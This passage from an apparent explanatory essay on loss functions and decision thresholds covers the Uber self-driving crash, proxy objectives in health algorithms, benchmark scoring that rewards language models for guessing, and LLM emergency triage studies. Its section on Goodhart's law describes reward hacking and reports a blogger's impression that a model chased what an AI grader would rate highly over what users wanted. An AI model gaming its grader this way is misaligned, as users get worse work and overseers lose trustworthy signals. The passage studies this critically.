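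At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible and the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator to the delay. Uber said it had added the delay because a false alarm could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently.

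After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

### What the label caused and what it did not

Relying on a single label delayed the system's recognition of danger by several seconds. The object's successive positions showed that it was moving across the road, whatever it was, but the system discarded that evidence each time it changed the label. It never labeled the woman a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, though with a stable label it might have inferred that goal from her movement.

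A system could instead have kept several possibilities open. Suppose it had estimated a 20% chance that the object would cross the SUV's path, while still predicting that the object would most likely follow the next lane. If hitting a person were 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the threshold for slowing down would be about 0.1%, far below 20%. A false alarm would also do much less harm if it made the SUV slow gently several seconds ahead than if it caused the emergency stop that worried Uber.

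The one-second delay was a separate fault in the decision rule. By the inequality above, waiting makes sense only if it adds little collision risk. ACAS X's delays come from a calculation that includes this risk, but Uber's delay lasted one second however little time was left. It began 1.2 seconds before impact, which left only 0.2 seconds to act.

The ban on hard braking when a collision was unavoidable was a fault in the objective, because it treated a faster impact as no worse than a slower one. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph.

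Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test vehicles in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although this does not show that the test vehicles had braked needlessly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. It also changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

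Two other safeguards failed for reasons unrelated to labels. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The other safeguard, the operator, was looking down for most of the last 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a cell phone as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

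### Planning by expected harm

Some newer planners for automated vehicles compare whole trajectories by the harm they might cause. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp calculate the risk to each person by multiplying the probability of each possible collision by the harm it would do to them. Their planner balances several principles, including keeping total risk low, protecting whoever faces the most risk, and treating people equally. They set a maximum acceptable risk and tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

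These principles can disagree. Suppose a death counts as a harm of 1, and one trajectory imposes an expected harm of 0.004 on a cyclist and none on the passenger, while another imposes 0.0025 on each. The first has the lower total, 0.004 against 0.005, but the second is better for whoever is worst off.

Later work by Trauth, Moller and Betz, *Toward Safer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describes a planner that accounts for pedestrians who might be hidden from view, for example behind a parked car. It estimates the chance that someone is there and the harm a collision would do, and keeps the expected harm below an adjustable limit. A planner that considers only detected objects would give these pedestrians no weight.

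### Blocking actions above a risk limit

The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of a safety violation soon after each available action. It bases these predictions on recent history instead of calculating a probability for every hidden state. It rules out actions whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 0.25, and picks the remaining action with the highest estimated value. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one, a fallback that the cap on disaster in the missile example lacked.

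The estimate of an action's value also depends on its risk. The controller has several learned estimates of how good each action is, and calculates

value = (1 − risk) × highest estimate + risk × lowest estimate.

It is therefore optimistic about safe actions and pessimistic about risky ones. In one test, the controller chose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. The table shows its results for adults alongside those of a learned controller that penalizes safety violations (Safe-PPO) and one that plans over probabilities of hidden states.

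| Controller | Time with low glucose | Time in target range | Time with high glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 4.2% | 82.0% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 1.9% | 76.0% | 22.1% |
| Planning over hidden states | 11.6% | 74.4% | 14.0% |

The risk-gated controller kept patients in the target range for longest, but Safe-PPO led to less than half as much time with low glucose. Judged only by time outside the range, the risk-gated controller is better if an hour of low glucose is less than 3.6 times as bad as an hour of high glucose. Some doctors might still prefer Safe-PPO, because low glucose can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within hours. Liu and colleagues set the risk limit by hand and found that raising it could substantially increase the time with low glucose.

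A limit on near-term risk can also fail to prevent danger further ahead. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, study robots whose next move is safe but leaves them no safe way to finish the task. Their method re-evaluates some moves by estimating whether the robot could still finish safely after each one. In six simulated settings, it reduced safety costs by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original controller's. To save computing time, it re-evaluates a move only after a warning sign, so it can miss dead ends that give no warning.

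Another way to preserve options is to make retreat possible. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the probability of a hazard and the time until it occurs. A second model, trained with a penalty for unnecessary interventions, decides whether the robot should continue, save its current position as a safe point, or return to an earlier safe point. For one robot controller, this reduced the rate of hazards such as arm collisions from 22.9% to 5.7%, with almost no change in task success. The robot still has to retreat before the harm occurs, because returning the arm to a safe position does not repair an object it has already dropped.

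### When alarms change how people respond

A one-shot loss table includes only the immediate loss from a false alarm. Each false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next one, an effect called alarm fatigue. The 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al.) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, so a designer cannot assume that an alert will lead to action. These percentages do not measure harm, because many of the overrides may have been correct.

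Suppose a hospital has 100 emergencies, and missing one is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital can use a sensitive alarm or a selective one, and doctors ignore true and false alarms at the same rate.

| Alarm | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Loss if doctors act on all alarms | Share of alarms acted on | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 900 | 1,400 | 50% | 5,700 |
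| Selective | 80 | 120 | 2,120 | 90% | 2,908 |

The sensitive alarm is better according to the loss table, but the selective one does about half as much harm when the calculation includes the doctors' behavior. If doctors could tell which alarms to ignore, the sensitive alarm might still be better, so the hospital would need to measure how they respond.

Pilots face a similar problem. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that frequent alerts on parallel approaches led some operators to turn off resolution advisories. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar says that TCAS is safe but tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they now do more often. The FAA now advises operators to minimize use of the mode that shows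 traffic warnings but gives no instructions.

ACAS X assigns a penalty to each alert to discourage needless ones, but its states describe the aircraft and not what pilots have learned from earlier alerts. A model could account for this learning by making the probability that a pilot responds depend on the share of recent alerts that were false alarms. An alert would then carry a higher expected penalty when it was likely to weaken pilots' response to later ones.

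People can also become less attentive when a system seldom needs them. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the final trip looked down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving. The NTSB called this a typical effect of "automation complacency". Uber had designed the one-second delay assuming the operator would be ready to brake, but the system's ordinary operation made that less likely.

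## Proxy objectives and how they fail

A system can estimate probabilities well, apply the right decision rule and still do harm if the quantity it predicts or minimizes is a stand-in for what matters. Designers use these stand-ins, or proxy objectives, because the real outcome is often slow or expensive to measure. For example, a hospital records every bill but not how much help each patient needed. A proxy can be the outcome a model predicts, the score people use to compare models, or the reward a computer maximizes during training or search.

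### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programs that offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at an academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's health-care costs, and patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the hospital's program.

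The researchers used medical records to compare about 6,000 Black patients with 44,000 White patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The software predicted costs well, as it was designed to, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Suppose a program accepts anyone whose expected costs are above $10,000 a year. Two people are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and has costs of $12,000, while the other struggles to get appointments and has costs of $9,000. Even with perfect cost predictions, the program would admit the first and reject the second.

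To estimate the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the borderline patients in both groups were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained models on different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison is probably a better guide to what changing the target alone can achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient was.

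The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical center, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Later work has examined how to choose both the target and the data used to predict it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving a model more information can make its decisions worse when its target is a proxy. Suppose two people had the same medical bills last year, but one lives next to a hospital and the other lives far away. The one who lives nearby is probably healthier, since people see a doctor for milder illnesses when the trip is short. But that person may also have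 higher bills next year, because visits are easy. Adding distance to the model would then improve its predictions of cost but worsen its ranking of people by need.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for finding a distorted target. Its developers used it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and found that 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased one.

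Even the best of these targets is a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. The sickest patients are also not always those who would benefit most from extra care, as the earlier example of two patients and one dose showed.

### Scores that favor the more harmful model

People usually choose between models by comparing their scores on test data. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and we assign a loss of 10 to each missed emergency and 1 to each false alarm. Two models each output only "refer" or "send home".

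| | Selective model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 68% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Total harm | 640 | 500 |

The selective model scores higher on accuracy, F1 and AUC, although it does more harm. The sensitive model finds 40 more emergencies and causes 260 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

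Each score has an implicit cost ratio below 6.5. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so its ratio is 1. For models with yes-or-no outputs, AUC is the average of the share of emergencies found and the share of other patients correctly sent home, so one miss lowers it as much as about 5.7 (850/150) false alarms. The ratio for F1 depends on the model's current score. For small changes it is (2 − F1)/F1, which is 2.1 for the selective model and 3.5 for the sensitive one.

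### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

This may be one reason models confidently state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text, also contributes. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this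 stage.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore better when

p > t = L / (1 + L).

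If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%, while with no penalty the threshold is zero. This is Chow's rule with "I don't know" as the deferral option. Of ten popular tests the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a reply containing factual errors.

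The researchers illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.09 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the ordinary test was therefore due to abstention rather than less knowledge.

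The main experiment tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing errors. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores with and without this consistency check.

| Model | Penalty not stated, scored by accuracy | Question states no penalty | Question states a penalty of 1 |
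|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary questions would reject the check for all four models, even though it reduced wrong answers. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every score. But we can learn little about abstaining from the gains with no penalty, because in that condition the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two rather than to decide whether to abstain.

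Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

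Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. A model usually has to infer that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A test that states the penalty does not measure this ability.

Models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that were wrong, partly right or missing. By this definition, the SimpleQA figures above give 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After an October update to the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave 88% for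 Google's leading model in late 2025. The update removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons over time are rough.

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon guessed less than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon had the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of all the models.

### When optimization finds the flaws

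A proxy that works well in ordinary cases can fail once a system searches for cases that score highly on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Suppose a robot generates several plans, a checker scores them, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score. The true value of a normal plan is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the checker scores it correctly. But one plan in 100 has a dangerous flaw that the checker cannot detect. Such a plan has a true value of −20 but scores 11.

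| Plans generated | Average score of chosen plan | Average true value | Chance that chosen plan is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 10.6 | −9.1 | 63% |

The checker scores 99% of plans correctly, and choosing the best of five is better than taking the first. With 100 plans, however, the robot will probably carry out a flawed one, even though the chosen plan's average score keeps rising. Purely random scoring errors would do less damage. If the true values and the errors were both normally distributed with the same spread, the chosen plan's true value would still rise with the number of plans, but half as fast as its score.

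*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. An AI model generated up to 75 candidate movements at a time from camera images and written instructions. A second simulation predicted the result of each, and the robot used the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the predictions by adding noise of about 10 cm to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 tasks ten times in each condition.

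| | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate predictions | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed predictions | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average across all tasks, choosing among more candidates still helped slightly, but the prediction errors removed about four fifths of the safety gain. Some groups of tasks became less safe. On one set of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions, increasing the candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202. The accurate score of the same movements fell slightly, safe completions dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50 runs, and runs with violations rose from 7 to 9. The researchers picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these examples show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

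An unsafe movement can be selected for two reasons. The first is that the predictions show the danger, but the score for progress outweighs the penalty for it. This is a fault in the scoring and can happen even with perfect predictions. The second is that the predictions fail to show the danger. To isolate this second cause, Khattar and colleagues reviewed saved decisions and excluded every movement that the simulation had predicted to be unsafe. With noisy positions, the remaining choices included 95 unsafe movements when there were 5 candidates and 161 when there were 75, none of which a filter based on the same predictions could have caught.

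Similar complaints arise about language models whose work other AI systems grade. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

### Penalties that lead to constant alarms or constant silence

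Designers who worry about missing emergencies may penalize misses very heavily. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a 60% chance of an emergency, 300 have a 15% chance and 600 have a 2% chance. Suppose also that missing an emergency is actually 10 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

| Cost ratio the system uses | Threshold | Patients referred | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Actual harm |
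|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 57 | 40 | 610 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 400 | 12 | 295 | 415 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0 | 883 | 883 |

With a ratio of 100, the threshold is below every patient's risk, so the system refers everyone and the model's estimates make no difference. This does more harm than treating the two errors as equal. A lopsided penalty in the other direction has the opposite effect. If a language model is never more than 95% sure of an answer, any penalty above 19 points for a wrong answer makes "I don't know" its best reply to every question.

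Always raising the alarm can be the right policy. If a miss really were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should refer all 1,000 patients. The policy is a mistake when the penalty for a miss is exaggerated or the calculation leaves out a harm that grows with the number of alarms, such as crowded wards or staff who stop responding.

In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained detectors of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, with a penalty of 2 points for missing ransomware and 0.5 for a false alarm. On average, these detectors missed 43% less ransomware than detectors trained with equal penalties. The best one missed 0.8% of ransomware and had an F1 of 0.99, so it was not simply flagging everything.

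The penalties of 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm represent a cost ratio of 4 only if correct decisions earn nothing. If a correct decision earned 1 point, as it did under the equal penalties, a miss would be 3 points worse than a correct decision and a false alarm 1.5 points worse, so the ratio would be 2. Elkan identified the same baseline problem in the German loan data.

Half of the 2,000 programs in the experiment were ransomware. The reported scores imply about 9 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless programs. If one program in 10,000 were ransomware and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 90 false alarms for each true one. With a cost ratio of 4, using the detector would then be worse than having none. The developers chose their best system by miss rate first, then F1, then training time. Applied strictly, this rule would favor a detector that flagged every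 program, because such a detector would miss nothing.

### Remedies and their limits

Using several measures can expose a fault that one measure hides. In the comparison of the selective and sensitive models, listing misses and false alarms separately would have shown the trade-off. But someone still has to weigh the measures against each other, and an arbitrary formula can set strange relative penalties for different outcomes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model that answers half the questions correctly and gets half of the rest wrong, these weights reward answering only when it is at least 67% sure. For a model with the same accuracy that gets only a tenth of the rest wrong, the threshold is 53%, so the model that guesses more has to be surer before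 another answer raises its score.

Several proxies can also share the same flaw. Total costs and avoidable costs both depend on access to care, so agreement between them would not show that either one measures how much care patients need.

An audit compares the proxy with the outcome that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap this way, which was possible because the hospital had diagnoses and test results as well as bills. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use. Auditors therefore have to decide what the program is for before they choose the test. They may also have to wait years for the outcomes, and some never appear in the records.

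Limiting optimization means searching less hard for the highest score. In the invented robot example, the best limit is five plans, but a designer could find that number only by knowing how often flawed plans occur and how much harm they do. Khattar and colleagues kept all 75 candidates but chose among them at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a greater chance. At the best settings, this reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. The best setting differed for each kind of error, and a designer may not know in advance which kind a system has.

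They also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress to match accurate scores from saved decisions. This worked well for one group of tasks, but when the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations over all the test tasks rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The adjustment maximized an average of safety and progress, so a gain in one could make up for a loss in the other.

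A system can also treat its objective as uncertain. Suppose the clinic's system assigns equal probability to the loss from a miss being 5 or 15 units. Expected loss is linear in this value, so the system should use the average, 10, and refer the patient with a 15% chance of an emergency. The uncertainty changes its behavior only if someone can tell it the true value. If the value is 5, it can send the patient home with an expected loss of 0.75 instead of 0.85. If the value is 15, it still refers the patient. Finding out therefore reduces expected loss by 0.05 units, and is worthwhile only if the process of finding out adds less loss than that.

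Accounting for uncertainty about the objective helps much more when a wrong objective could lead to disaster. A robot that generated 100 plans could calculate that the highest-scoring one was probably flawed, and ask a person to inspect it before acting. But this works only if the system's list of possible objectives or flaws includes the real one. Health-care software that was choosing between predicting total costs and avoidable costs would not consider predicting illness.

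## Emergency triage by language models and the costs their choices imply

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives the public medical advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The first independent test found that the service sent fewer than half of clear emergencies to hospital. A later reanalysis examined whether the service had underestimated the danger or had given too little weight to the harm of missing an emergency.

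### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 medical scenarios, each written both with and without data such as vital signs. Three physicians assigned each of these 60 cases a level of urgency, or two adjacent levels if both were reasonable. The researchers then made 16 variants of each case by changing details such as the patient's race and whether someone had played down the symptoms. The table shows the results for cases with a single correct level.

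| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. The service missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses to the asthma scenario and in 5 of 32 responses to the other, diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an additional test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, it missed none of 128. A reviewer of the Ramaswamy study also objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because the changed details barely affected the advice.

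The service often described the danger correctly. In one asthma case, it called the patient's carbon dioxide level an early sign of poor breathing, but noted reassuringly that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some DKA cases, it named the condition and still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Pulse reported that OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

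In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one variant of each case. For the four emergency cases, the share of answers that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the evaluation format.

| Format | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answered in free text | 50% |
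| The same message, answered with a letter | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" was advice to see someone the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department in certain cases, such as a high glucose reading. The graders had to score this as "within 24–48 hours". A clinician who checked a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's miss rate would be 16% (5 of 32) instead of 52%. The correct label remains in dispute, because this one clinician disagreed with three physicians who had consulted guidelines.

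### Separating the estimate from the priority

Yamin and colleagues used the same cases to separate the two possible faults. They first asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In a separate conversation, they asked it to answer yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency room now. They then looked for the threshold that best explained the model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

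That threshold gives the implied cost ratio. For example, if a model refers exactly those patients whose stated probability is at least 20%, it acts as if a miss were (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't follow an exact cutoff, so the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of referral at each stated probability and used the point where that chance was 50%.

They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The main analysis covered 576 cases, including the 64 emergencies, and left out the 384 borderline ones. ChatGPT Health had found 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The other models in the main comparison found 94% to 100%, with false alarms in 12% to 28%.

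Even the worst combination of those figures, 94% and 28%, would mean 29 fewer misses and about 92 more false alarms than ChatGPT Health. That is an improvement if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

All the models ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the differences in performance to priorities rather than diagnostic ability. However, the 64 emergencies are variants of only four case descriptions, so these AUCs are weak evidence of how well the models would rank other emergencies.

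An expanded analysis covered 1,248 cases, including 640 emergencies, and gave AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 for models at high reasoning effort. But in 448 of the 640 emergencies, the physicians would also have accepted seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, so many "misses" in this analysis would have counted as correct in the original study.

### Stating a cost ratio in the prompt

The researchers then stated the cost of each error, using seven cost ratios from 0.01 to 100, and asked the models to minimize expected cost. With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, found roughly 50% more emergencies in the main analysis without raising more false alarms, and roughly 30% more in the expanded analysis with slightly more false alarms.

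| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

When the prompt stated no cost ratio, the models' choices implied ratios that favored avoiding misses, moderately to strongly depending on the model and the level of reasoning. A clinic that switched models, or reduced reasoning to save money, could therefore change its cost ratio without knowing it.

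Models weighted toward safety can still miss emergencies if their probability estimates are too low. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of needing emergency care when the correct figure is 60%. With an implied cost ratio of 5, its threshold for referral is 17%, so it does not refer the patient. Stating a ratio of 10 lowers the threshold to 9%, and the model then refers the patient, even though the original error was in the estimate. The success of the prompts therefore shows that stating costs can improve decisions. It does not show that wrong priorities caused the errors, because most of the models were poorly calibrated.

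### What a different threshold does not explain

Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions and safeguards. They used GPT-5-mini as a substitute, partly because its decisions most closely matched the service's published ones.

A different threshold explains only part of the gap. At the service's false-alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have found more emergencies than the service did. One possible explanation is that the service did not apply a single cost ratio consistently.

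The original study also offered four levels of urgency, while the reanalysis asked a yes-or-no question. The available options affect the threshold. Suppose that, in an emergency, sending a patient home causes 10 units of harm and a next-day appointment causes 4. If there is no emergency, a referral causes 1 unit and an appointment 0.2. The other outcomes cause none. Referral is then better than sending the patient home when the probability of an emergency is above 9.1%, but better than the appointment only when it is above 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or 16.7%. An analyst who saw the 16.7% threshold and assumed that the alternative was going home would infer that a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, when it is 10 times as bad.

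Some evidence suggests that models lose information between reading a case and choosing an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models. Using activity from when a model read a case, the classifiers could tell whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. They did worse using activity from just before the model chose an answer letter. But a classifier's ability to extract this information does not show that the model would use it, and the study covered only 60 cases.

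### Costs recovered from diagnosis decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". In each task a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers used its choices to estimate the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral.

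They used a standard model of choice from economics, which assumes that actions with lower expected loss are more likely but not certain. If L(a) is the expected loss of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(−L(a)) / Σ exp(−L(b)),

where the sum covers all available actions. The estimated costs are those that make the observed choices most probable.

With costs of 10 and 1 and no option to defer, the formula gives the patient with a 15% chance of an emergency a 66% chance of referral. With costs of 50 and 5, the chance of referral is 96%. The ratio of the costs determines how likely an emergency must be for referral to be the better choice, and the size of the costs determines how reliably the model makes the better choice. Yamin and colleagues report only the ratios, because raising both costs in proportion has the same effect on behavior as making the choices less random.

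They then checked how often each model's decisions had the lowest expected loss, given its stated probabilities and one of two sets of costs. The last column shows the result when the prompt included the probability the model had stated earlier and the costs were re-estimated from the new decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from choices | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
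|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

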